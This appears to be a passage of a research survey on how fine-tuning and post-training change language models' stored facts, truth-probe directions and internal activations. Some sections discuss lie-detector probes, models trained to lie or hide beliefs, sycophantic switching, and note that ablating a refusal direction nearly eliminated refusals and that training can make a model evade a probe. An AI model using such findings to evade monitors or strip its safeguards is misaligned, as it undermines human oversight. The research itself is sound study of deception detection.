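They explain the pattern with a simple model of memory, in which the score of answer y for subject x is

s = u(y) · W k(x)

Here k(x) is the subject's key, as in ROME, and u(y) is the output direction of the answer. When training changes W to teach a new subject, each old subject's scores change by the new subject's score changes multiplied by the overlap between the two subjects' keys. Suppose that learning "Bergadena is in Greece" raises Greece by 2 relative to Italy for Bergadena. If the overlap between Bergadena's key and Milan's is 0.71, Greece rises by 1.42 relative to Italy for Milan. If Italy was ahead by only 1 for Milan before training, Greece now scores higher. With an overlap of 0.45, Greece would rise by only 0.9, and Italy would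 still score higher.

The experiment is strong evidence against the capacity explanation, since the model learned a million facts with little loss when their subjects had unusual names. It is weaker evidence against a learned habit, because a habit might also spread most to similar-looking questions. For example, a model could learn to guess countries for strings like "Loc_fcfb46ee" without guessing for Milan.

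Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the spread of hallucinations depends in large part on wording. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on reasoning tasks about people who were new to the model. Accuracy fell by 16.6 points on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7 points on tasks with the same meaning in different words.

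Kaplan and colleagues' internal measurements support interference more directly. At the middle layer, the vectors for places in the held-out questions moved by a cosine distance of about 0.11 when the model learned name-like places, compared with 0.05 when it learned identifiers. But cosine distance doesn't measure whether the vector for Milan still carries the information that Milan is in Italy.

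### Self-distillation

Kaplan and colleagues greatly reduced forgetting with self-distillation, which penalises a model for departing from its own earlier predictions. They trained the model on known facts for one pass and kept a frozen copy. They then continued on known and new facts together, minimising

loss = prediction error + λ × divergence from the copy

The divergence measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from the copy's, and λ sets the penalty's strength. With the penalty, held-out accuracy ended about 2 points below its peak, instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts.

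The table compares self-distillation with methods that restrict changes to the weights, each at its best setting. Elastic weight consolidation puts the largest penalty on changing the weights that seem to matter most to known facts.

| Method | Held-out known facts (%) | New facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Weight decay | 80.4 | 90.9 |
| Penalty on distance from earlier weights | 80.9 | 94.9 |
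| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-distillation | 90.8 | 93.4 |

LoRA tends to create intruder dimensions, but it forgot somewhat less than ordinary fine-tuning after learning the same share of new facts. Still, restricting the update to low rank protected old facts much less than restricting the outputs did. Kaplan and colleagues attribute this to a penalty on weights limiting all changes alike, including those that would not disturb any old fact.

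The penalty worked when applied only to the 76 tokens to which the copy assigned the highest probability at each position, but applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect on forgetting. Self-distillation also kept the middle-layer vectors for held-out places about as stable as they were when the model learned random identifiers. A penalty on outputs thus preserved internal representations too, even though training could update every layer.

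Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses. Ordinary fine-tuning left factual accuracy 7.4 points below the highest level reached in any run, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation and 0.9 points for attention-only training. These differences are based on only 229 questions. Relative to its own starting accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning lost 2.6 points, or about six questions, while the other two methods gained a little. Attention-only training also improved response quality the least.

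### Whether the lost facts are erased

Kaplan and colleagues accept that some of the lost facts may still be in the model, and one of their results suggests this. Training only on HighlyKnown facts reduced accuracy on held-out WeaklyKnown facts from about 16 per cent to 4 or 5 per cent, even though the training data contained no new facts that could have displaced or disturbed the WeaklyKnown ones.

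Palit and colleagues show that facts can disappear from a model's answers and partly return without retraining on them. They taught their attention-only transformer about two groups of invented people. Each attribute, such as home town, had a list of possible answers, and the two groups drew on different halves of it. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers came from the second group's half. Recall of the first group collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It partly recovered as training continued, even though the first group never reappeared in the data, and then declined more slowly.

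The collapse happens because questions about different people share most of their wording. Early training steps therefore push the representations of all these people in a common direction, which favours the new answers. Suppose Boston is the right answer for someone in the first group and scores 2 points above the best city in the other half. If the common shift raises every city in the other half by 3 points, Boston no longer scores highest, but it may still beat the other cities in its own half. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift makes its predictions worse, and training partly reverses it. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shift from the model's scores, the collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline, which came from changes specific to each fact.

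They found a similar pattern in OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model. When they taught it about invented people, its recall of facts from CounterFact collapsed and then recovered. When they taught it which companies made various real products, recall did not recover. In both cases, removing the strongest singular direction from each matrix's update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Removing the strongest direction also lost some new facts, but the edited model still recalled more old facts than an unedited model that recalled the same number of new facts. Much of the damage that hid the old facts was therefore in a single direction of each matrix's update, and the affected matrices were spread across all the layers.

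Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on new facts and recovered old ones by putting a small set of known facts at the end of the training data. When these known facts made up 20 per cent of the data, accuracy approached that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing them throughout the data worked less well. Accuracy also recovered for kinds of fact that the final set didn't include, so the model wasn't just relearning what it had lost.

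Attention to people's names fell as Dang and colleagues' model learned new facts and rose again in the final stage, as Ghosal and colleagues' proof would suggest. But attention to names can't be the whole explanation, because when Dang and colleagues penalised changes to the outputs of the attention blocks, accuracy on real-world questions improved even though attention to the names in them fell further.

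Measuring probabilities can also reveal facts that no longer appear in a model's answers. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training a model on facts one after another. The model later gave no correct answers about some facts it had learned from repeated statements. Most of its wrong answers gave the newest fact instead. Yet statements of the older facts kept about 69 per cent of the log-probability they had gained in training. This is only modest evidence that the facts survived, because a model can remember the wording of a sentence without being able to use what it states.

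Facts that survive at first may still disappear if training continues. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that never used half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules when generating text, but they could still interpret those rules in a prompt for orders of magnitude more training steps. Their internal representations of the rules barely changed during that time, but eventually decayed too.

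The models stopped using the rules after a time inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the representations decayed after a time inversely proportional to its square. Halving the learning rate would therefore double the first time and quadruple the second. Luo and colleagues saw a similar delay in a bilingual model that they fine-tuned on one language. If facts about the world behave like grammar rules and languages, a short run could suppress an answer and a much longer one could erase the knowledge behind it, even with the same data and the same trainable weights.

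## What truth probes show after fine-tuning

When a fine-tuned model stops giving an answer, its outputs alone may not show whether training erased the fact or only suppressed it. A truth probe could show which happened, but only if it measured the same thing before and after training.

### How to build a truth probe

Experimenters run statements they know to be true or false through the model and record the activation vector for each at one token in one layer. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words, and chose the token by activation patching. They found that in LLaMA 2 13B, the vectors at the end of a statement strongly affected whether the model labelled it true or false, so they used the vector at the full stop in layer 15 of 40.

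Their simplest probe subtracts the average vector for false statements from the average vector for true ones:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

P(true) = σ(θ · x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here x is a statement's vector minus the dataset's average vector, and σ converts the score into a number between 0 and 1. The more common method, logistic regression, uses P(true) = σ(w · x + b) and chooses the w and b that best fit the probabilities to the labels.

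The two methods can find different directions. Suppose that t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, that an unrelated feature f is 3 or −3 equally often, and that the model stores both in the vector (t + f, f). The average vectors for true and false statements are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so θ = (2, 0), which is how the vector changes when a false statement becomes true. But the first entry also contains f, so θ misclassifies half of the statements. Logistic regression would find the direction (1, −1), because (t + f) − f = t, and would classify every statement correctly. However, adding (1, −1) to a vector would change f as well as t.

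### New topics and negated sentences

A probe that detects truth should work on statements unlike its training examples. In the larger LLaMA 2 models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95 per cent of statements about Spanish words.

Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their probes were just measuring how likely a sentence was. The likelier version of a negated sentence is often false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model's most probable country is France. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where the false statements tended to be likelier, so the truth probes must have used something other than likelihood.

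Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had less success with negation. They trained small neural networks on vectors from the late layers of LLaMA 30B. With last-layer vectors, these probes classified 82.6 per cent of scientific statements correctly, but 40.8 per cent of negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 52.6 per cent. Marks and Tegmark, who used simpler probes in earlier layers, found that training on negations did help.

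Levinstein and Herrmann also object that a probe may pick up some property that true statements share, such as being widely believed. This objection is harder to answer, and fine-tuning makes the problem worse. After a model has trained on the cake documents, a probe that detects how often a claim is asserted could classify 450°F as true whether or not the model relied on that figure.

A model might also group a false claim with true ones because of the text around it. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) showed that a truth direction can form in a one-layer transformer because true statements tend to appear near other true statements. Separating true from false then helps the model predict what comes next. Documents that surround the 450°F claim with accurate statements about baking could similarly lead a model to group that claim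 with true ones.

### Steering along the probe's direction

To find out whether a model uses the direction that a probe has found, experimenters push activations along it and watch the output. Marks and Tegmark gave models a few statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by one without a label. When the last statement was false, they added the probe's direction to its vectors. With D standing for P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), they measured

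effect = (D(false, steered) − D(false)) / (D(true) − D(false))

An effect of 0 means steering did nothing. An effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. A reverse experiment pushed true statements towards falsehood. The table gives results for LLaMA 2 13B on statements about Spanish words.

| Probe's training text | Method | False to true | True to false |
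|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and their negations | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and their negations | difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The two methods classified these statements about equally well, but the difference of means was much better for steering. The gap was smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model.

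The bottom row shows that successful steering doesn't prove a direction represents truth. Steering along a direction that separates likely from unlikely text also changed many of the model's labels, probably because the true statements about Spanish words were nearly always more likely than the false ones.

A probe can also decode information that the model doesn't use. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to an uncle whose predictions about stock prices are always wrong. His nephew could forecast prices perfectly by reversing those predictions, but the uncle would not believe the nephew's forecasts or buy shares based on them.

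### Old probes and refitted probes

Suppose a model represents true statements as (1, 0) and false ones as (−1, 0), and fine-tuning changes these to (0, 1) and (0, −1). The old probe, θ = (2, 0), now gives every statement a score of 0. A refitted probe would still separate true from false perfectly, because fine-tuning rotated the direction that encodes truth without removing the information.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that probes often lose accuracy after fine-tuning, at least when they detect properties such as harmful requests and personal information. It measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After LoRA training, the AUC of the old probes fell by at least 0.05 in 43 per cent of comparisons. Refitting the probes to the new activations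 recovered most of the loss.

Real changes can be more complicated than a rotation. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the accuracy of old probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps, and undoing the rotation corrected only about half of the drift.

Large rotations can also be harmless. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that the direction separating harmful from harmless requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees in models derived from the same base model, yet the old probes worked about as well as before. One reason is that activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore compare two probe directions a and b with a cosine that takes this into account:

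cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. For example, the ordinary cosine between (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 0.71. If the activations have a variance of 1 in the first entry and only 0.01 in the second, the weighted cosine is 0.995, and the two probes would rank statements almost identically. The weighted cosine explained 98 per cent of the variance in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine.

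### Marks left by training

Refitting creates a different problem, because the new probe may detect the fine-tuning itself. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong answers, then trained probes to tell the two copies' activations apart. In the original models, the same procedure separated correct from wrong answers with an AUC between 0.725 and 0.838. After fine-tuning, the AUC for separating the copies was almost 1, and four of the five models reached this within the first three layers.

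Zolfaghari also trained pairs of copies on random subsets of data that had nothing to do with honesty, and probes separated these copies with an AUC of at least 0.99 from the first layer. Separating the honest and dishonest copies with a probe is therefore not enough to show that training gave the models a clear internal marker of falsehood. The direction that separated the control copies was nearly at right angles to the one that separated the honest and dishonest copies, but this is weak evidence that the second direction has to do with honesty. Training would leave a different mark on each pair, and two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles.

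In four of the models, the honesty probes also worked almost perfectly on exam questions, as they would if they were detecting the adapter. But their AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded versions of the original questions. This drop is harder to explain. A probe that detected truth should have worked on both sets of questions.

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change a model's activations even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the activations of fine-tuned models with those of the original models on the first five tokens of random web pages. In a small Gemma model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the average difference corresponded to words such as "culinary". Adding this difference to the activations made the model put recipes into its answers to unrelated requests. Mixing ordinary pretraining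 text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the effect.

Suppose such a mark adds the same vector c to every activation. A statement's score changes from θ · x to θ · x + θ · c, so every statement looks truer, or every statement looks falser, by the same amount. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* uses a calibration that removes this error:

calibrated score = (s − s_false) / (s_true − s_false)

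Here s is the score of the statement being tested, and s_false and s_true are the same model's average scores for ordinary false and true statements. All three scores contain θ · c, which cancels. The calibration would not remove a shift that affected only statements about baking.

Luo and colleagues reduced the risk by fitting their probes only on grammar rules that the fine-tuning text still used, then testing them on the rules it omitted. A probe could succeed only if the model represented both sets of rules in the same way. Failure would have been ambiguous, because the model could have either lost the omitted rules or represented them differently from the others.

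### Different kinds of truth

Ying and colleagues tested how far probes generalise in Llama 3.3 70B. A probe trained on any one of five kinds of statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the others, but failed almost completely on two kinds of lie, with an AUC of about 0.55.

One kind of lie was sycophantic. The model first answered a science or mathematics question, then was asked the same question by a user who claimed relevant expertise and preferred another answer. Ying and colleagues counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. The other kind came from a prompt that told the model to pretend to be dishonest. Because the user then expected falsehoods, the researchers counted true statements as lies. With these labels, a perfect probe for literal truth would score 0 and a perfect probe for what the user expected would score 1. The result of 0.55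 suggests that the probes were measuring neither.

A single probe trained on all the datasets worked well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has some truth directions that apply to almost all kinds of statement and others that apply to only a few. But the general directions may matter less to the model's answers. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B along these directions, most of the specialised ones slightly strengthened its preference for correct answers, while the general one slightly weakened it.

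### Role-play and default beliefs

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* describes several ways of training Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures. The researchers tested the fine-tuned models on claims that the figures would have accepted but that are now considered false. For example, a model playing Charles Darwin may say that a luminiferous aether carries light waves. The researchers refitted and calibrated a probe for each model.

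The table compares two kinds of role-play training with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on harmful material in a narrow field makes it behave badly in general. Open Character Training combines preference optimisation with training on self-descriptions written in character. The misaligned model's probe result concerns false claims about historical atrocities, while its other results cover a wider range of statements.

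| Training | Rise in calibrated truth score | Claim defended when challenged (%) | Claim used in reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2 | 34.5 |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3 | 70.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56 | 82 |

The model trained on example answers identified itself as the character 98 per cent of the time, but the training barely changed how it represented the character's false beliefs. Training raised the truth score of those claims by only 0.05, to 0.43, so most of the apparent partial belief was there before training. Open Character Training made the model defend its claims roughly as often as the misaligned model did but changed the probe's results much less, so the tests of belief disagree here too.

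In these probe tests, the researchers supplied the false statements as if a user had written them. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, instead collected falsehoods that models produced while playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They defined a model's default belief as what its ordinary assistant persona says consistently when it has no incentive to lie, and checked for consistency by sampling five answers to each question. They then tested whether the outputs of eight existing probes matched the default belief or the character's.

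Many of the probes failed, especially when the true and false answers both appeared under the same character prompt. To find out why, von Klinski and colleagues built three further tests in which truth conflicted with something that usually accompanies it:

- Likelihood: earlier examples in the prompt rewarded wrong answers, which made a wrong answer more probable than the right one.
- The character's belief: the prompt said that the character privately believed something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to say so.
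- Obedience: the prompt asked for an answer in square brackets, and the choices were a correct sum in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets.

Every existing probe failed at least one of these tests. A new probe passed all three after training on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with the instructions.

Default belief is a useful standard for role-play, but it can't show whether fine-tuning has changed a belief. The cake model outputs 450°F in its ordinary persona, so 450°F is its default belief by this definition, whatever its activations represent.

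### The lack of clean ground truth

To validate a probe for belief, an experimenter needs models whose beliefs are already known. One idea is to fine-tune a model to believe one thing and say another. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that this doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to establish what the fine-tuned model believes. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned only to produce wrong answers when it sees the name.

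Prompts raise the same difficulty because they can change what a model believes as well as what it outputs. In Ying and colleagues' sycophancy test, a user claims a doctorate in mathematics and prefers answer A, which is some evidence for A. If the model switches to A, it may have changed its belief because of that evidence rather than lied.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie or keep secrets, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They then trained 13 models whose written reasoning stated the hidden belief. Some treated every user as a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. The belief also affected tasks outside the training data, such as choosing feminine forms in a French translation.

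Probes that detected prompted lies did much worse on these models. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so chance is 0.5. It fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for one probe and from 0.81 to 0.65 for another. The researchers had trained new probes for every model, so out-of-date probes can't explain the drop. The second probe still scored 0.85 when a prompt produced the same behaviour in the gender models, so fine-tuning itself probably caused its decline.

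Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in their method. Showing that a model holds a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection, so their models cover only lies that someone can detect in at least one setting. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) adds that training can make a model evade a probe, and recommends combining probes with other checks.

### Checks for a before-and-after study

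In a convincing study of the cake model, the experimenters would choose the probe's layer and training statements before testing any claims about baking. If they looked at the results first, they could probably find a layer to support either conclusion, since there are 80. They would fit separate probes to the old and new models, using general facts that the cake documents didn't mention, and would report the old probe's results as well.

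The experiment would also need two control models. The first would be trained the same way, but on documents that give the correct temperature, 350°F. If the score for 450°F rose in the cake model but not in this control, neither the adapter nor the subject of baking could explain the rise. The second would be trained on documents that mention 450°F just as often but call it a mistake, which would show whether the probe was responding to familiarity with that figure.

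The test statements should include paraphrases and negations. The experimenter should then steer the new model's representation of the 450°F claim towards falsehood and see whether its oven code goes back to 350°F.

To compare updates at different depths, the study would have to apply the probe above all the trained layers, because in the frozen layers below them the probe would give the same result for a given statement before and after fine-tuning.

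## Base and post-trained models compared from the inside

Post-training usually changes weights in every layer. Some developers publish both the base model and the finished assistant, and a few also publish the versions in between. Researchers can therefore run the same text through a model before and after post-training and compare its internal activations.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

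In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

If the hypothesis is right, a few examples should be enough to make a good assistant. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 prompts and responses, most of them from web forums. Crowd workers compared its responses to 300 new prompts with GPT-4's and rated them at least as good in 43 per cent of cases. They also generally preferred its responses to those of a copy of LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

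This is good evidence that a base model can become a useful assistant without learning much, but the far heavier post-training of commercial models may change more. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) makes this objection to several such studies, which show that superficial methods can align a model to some degree but don't establish how superficial alignment is.

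The word "superficial" is also vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that supporters appeal to three separate findings: a few examples are enough, changing a few parameters is enough, and a good prompt is enough. None of these findings concerns depth, since a change that needs little data and few parameters could be in any layer. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if the location thesis is false.

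### Wrappers

An early attempt to look inside the models used artificial tasks, in which the experimenters knew exactly what a model had learned. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small transformers to count letters in strings, then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more b than a. A model could get the right answer on these strings by counting the a's, which it had already learned to do, and adding one. A model that did this would answer 4 for a string with three a's and seven b's.

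Models that had rarely counted b's in pretraining seemed to learn a shortcut, applying a small transformation, such as adding one, to the output of an old ability. Jain and colleagues call this added step a wrapper. If f is the old ability and g is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)).

Three tests supported this account. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons made the models count a's again and made them worse at the new task. Simple probes could still decode the number of a's from the fine-tuned models' activations. When the researchers retrained the models to count a's, the ability returned faster than a comparable model could learn it.

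They also took models that write short children's stories and fine-tuned them to stop using plot twists. One of these put twists in 12 per cent of its stories, as did a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. After both models were trained for 30 steps on stories with twists, the fine-tuned model used them in 56 per cent of its stories and the control in 31 per cent.

Wrapper components were often in the upper half of the network, which fits the location thesis. But fine-tuning did not always leave the old ability intact. When the learning rate was ten times higher, probes decoded the number of a's less accurately from models that had learned the shortcut, although the architecture and the trainable weights were the same. A wrapper also doesn't have to be in the upper layers, since early weights could set a flag that reverses an answer later, as in the toy model of the Eiffel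 Tower.

### Truth directions before and after post-training

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of two full-sized models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B: the base model, a version with only supervised fine-tuning, and the finished "instruct" model.

The researchers began with a form of causal tracing. The model reads a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and the experimenter replaces one activation with the corresponding one from "The city of Paris is in France". If the model then favours "TRUE", that activation carries some of the relevant information. Repeating this for every layer and token maps where the information is. In the Llama models, the maps from before and after post-training correlated at about 0.98 or higher.

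These correlations may overstate how similar the maps are, because Du and colleagues set values in the weaker half of the scale to zero before comparing them. The maps also can't show that the stored facts are unchanged, because tracing locates only activations.

Activations copied from the base models almost always worked in the post-trained models, but activations copied in the other direction often did not. Post-training therefore seems to have kept the old representations usable while adding new ones.

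Du and colleagues also built difference-of-means truth probes. They trained each probe on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. The table gives results for the instruct version of Llama, using either its own truth direction or the base model's. For steering, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model confidently reversed its true-or-false labels.

| Test statements | Accuracy, own probe (%) | Accuracy, base probe (%) | Steering, own direction | Steering, base direction |
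|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7 | 95.9 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2 | 98.9 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7 | 92.2 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8 | 96.5 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2 | 95.1 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5 | 80.9 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's truth direction worked about as well as the post-trained model's own, both for reading the post-trained model's activations and for changing its labels. Because Du and colleagues did not refit the base probe, this is good evidence that the truth direction stayed in place during post-training.

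The same approach did detect a change in how models refuse harmful requests. Removing the instruct model's own refusal direction from its activations cut refusals from 98 to 1 per cent, while removing the base model's refusal direction left them at 95 per cent. Post-training can therefore leave one direction almost unchanged while replacing another.

Post-training also changes how confident models are. Some neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, affect confidence by making the model's probabilities more or less extreme, with little effect on which token is most likely. Du and colleagues found largely the same entropy neurons in the base and post-trained models, and conclude that these neurons don't explain the difference in confidence. But they identified the neurons by their output weights, and the models might still activate the same neurons to different degrees.

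Ordinary post-training isn't meant to change a model's factual beliefs, such as which country Paris is in, so it isn't very surprising that the truth direction survived. Judgements that post-training does change are a harder case.

### A judgement that post-training made worse

Laubrock compared six base models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, to their post-trained versions on the question of whether a human or an AI had written a text. The texts were German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries. All the evidence is in the prompt, so a wrong answer can't result from a forgotten fact.

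For each text, he measured the model's preference between the two answers:

score = log P("AI") − log P("human")

From these scores he calculated sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"), a measure from psychology of how well a judge tells two classes apart:

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

Here AUC is the probability that an AI text scores higher than a human one, and z converts this probability into standard deviations on a normal curve. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and gives a d′ of 0. An AUC of 0.76 gives a d′ of about 1, and 0.24 gives about −1.

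Sensitivity (d′) doesn't depend on whether a model is biased towards one answer. A bias towards "human" on every text lowers all the model's scores by the same amount without changing their order. A negative d′ therefore means that the model tends to score human texts as more AI-like than AI texts, which such a bias can't cause.

Probes on the models' activations separated the two classes well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspaper articles and 3.70 for the summaries. The models' own answers separated them much less well. The table shows the sensitivity of those answers before and after post-training, with the same plain prompt.

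| Model | Chat messages | Newspaper articles | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

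Sensitivity fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons, and the average change across the six families was −0.34 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11). Individual comparisons did not show the decline as reliably. When Laubrock tried three wordings of the prompt, only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with every wording.

The preferences behind these models' answers changed, but a person using the models might not have noticed any decline, because many of them gave the same answer to nearly every text.

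Putting 16 correctly labelled texts in the prompt improved most of Laubrock's models, but in all five comparisons the post-trained model still did worse than its base model. This suggests that the gap was not just due to a false belief about AI writing that a few examples could correct.

The probe results are weak evidence that the models secretly believed the right answer. A simple classifier using word frequencies did at least as well, so the probes may have detected little more than word choice. In the Gemma and Qwen models, a probe trained on newspaper articles ranked the chat messages the wrong way round. What the probes detected is a poor candidate for a belief about authorship by Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity. It is still a good test case for the narrower question of whether post-training changed the information in the activations or how the model used it.

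### Joining the layers of two checkpoints

Apertus and OLMo 2 have public checkpoints from just after supervised fine-tuning, and most of the decline on textbook summaries had already happened by then. Laubrock used model stitching to find which of the 32 layers in each model were responsible. The residual stream can pass unchanged from one checkpoint's layers to the other's because both checkpoints come from the same pretrained weights.

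| Lower layers | Upper layers | Apertus | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| Tuned | Tuned | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Base (first 8 in Apertus, 16 in OLMo 2) | Tuned | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| Tuned (first 8 in Apertus, 6 in OLMo 2) | Base | −0.50 | −0.48 |

Apertus regained its ability to tell the texts apart when eight early layers came from the base model, even though the 24 layers above them were tuned, and lost it in the reverse arrangement. If post-training had changed only a final stage that puts answers into words, the upper layers would have determined the result.

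The second Apertus hybrid is hard to interpret, though, because its score of −0.50 is well below either parent's and it put only 39 per cent of its probability on the two answer words. Another hybrid, with one tuned layer at the bottom, scored 0.73, better than either parent. Six of 18 Apertus hybrids and 4 of 18 OLMo 2 hybrids scored reliably outside their parents' range.

Stitching doesn't disrupt every judgement in this way. When the same hybrids judged whether factual statements were true, they stayed within or close to their parents' range. But the models did well on those statements, and a small disturbance may matter more when a judgement is near chance.

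The chat messages support only half of the result. Using the base model's early layers again removed most or all of the effect of fine-tuning, but producing the effect required 16 early layers from the fine-tuned model, half the network.

### Swapping the states at different words

Stitching shows which weights matter but not which part of the prompt carries their effect, so Laubrock patched activations between the two checkpoints, one part of the prompt at a time.

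At layer 16, replacing the tuned Apertus model's states at the text with the base model's had almost no effect, changing its score from −0.04 to −0.11. Replacing the states after the text, at the question and the answer cue, raised its score to 0.41, close to the base model's 0.43. The reverse swap lowered the base model's score from 0.43 to −0.42. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

The text states may still have mattered. By layer 16, attention has already moved information from the text into the later tokens' states, so replacing the text states there may come too late to make a difference. Laubrock therefore repeated the swap at 12 depths. In OLMo 2, the text states carried none of the change at any depth. In Apertus, the tuned model's text states carried 22 to 46 per cent of the change into the base model at layers 2 to 12, and none from layer 14 upwards.

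In the lower layers of both models, some of the change also occurred at the instruction before the text. That instruction lists the two possible answers, so post-training may have changed how the models represented the task before they processed any of the text.

Results were similar for probes trained on one version and tested on the other. They lost little accuracy on the text of the statement, but lost between 0.7 and 1.9 points of d′ on average in the upper third of the network at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. This fits with Du and colleagues' results, since they took their truth directions from the end of the statement, before any question.

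Refitted probes could still separate the classes at the last token, but in four of the six families they did so less well than before on at least one set of texts. Some information may therefore have been lost before the answer was produced, as well as misread.

### A judgement that post-training repaired

The opposite happened with negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes perfectly separated the true ones from the false in all six base models, but several models didn't use this information in their answers. After post-training, the sensitivity of the answers rose from −0.88 to 4.54 in Apertus, the test's maximum, and from 0.80 to 3.10 in OLMo 2. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged these statements perfectly.

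Post-training changed the models' answers about ordinary factual statements much less than their answers about negated ones. On ordinary statements, the base models' answers were already nearly as accurate as the probes, which suggests that the remaining errors came mainly from missing knowledge. Negated statements require a model to combine a fact with the word "not", and the base models did this internally but did not use the result in their answers.

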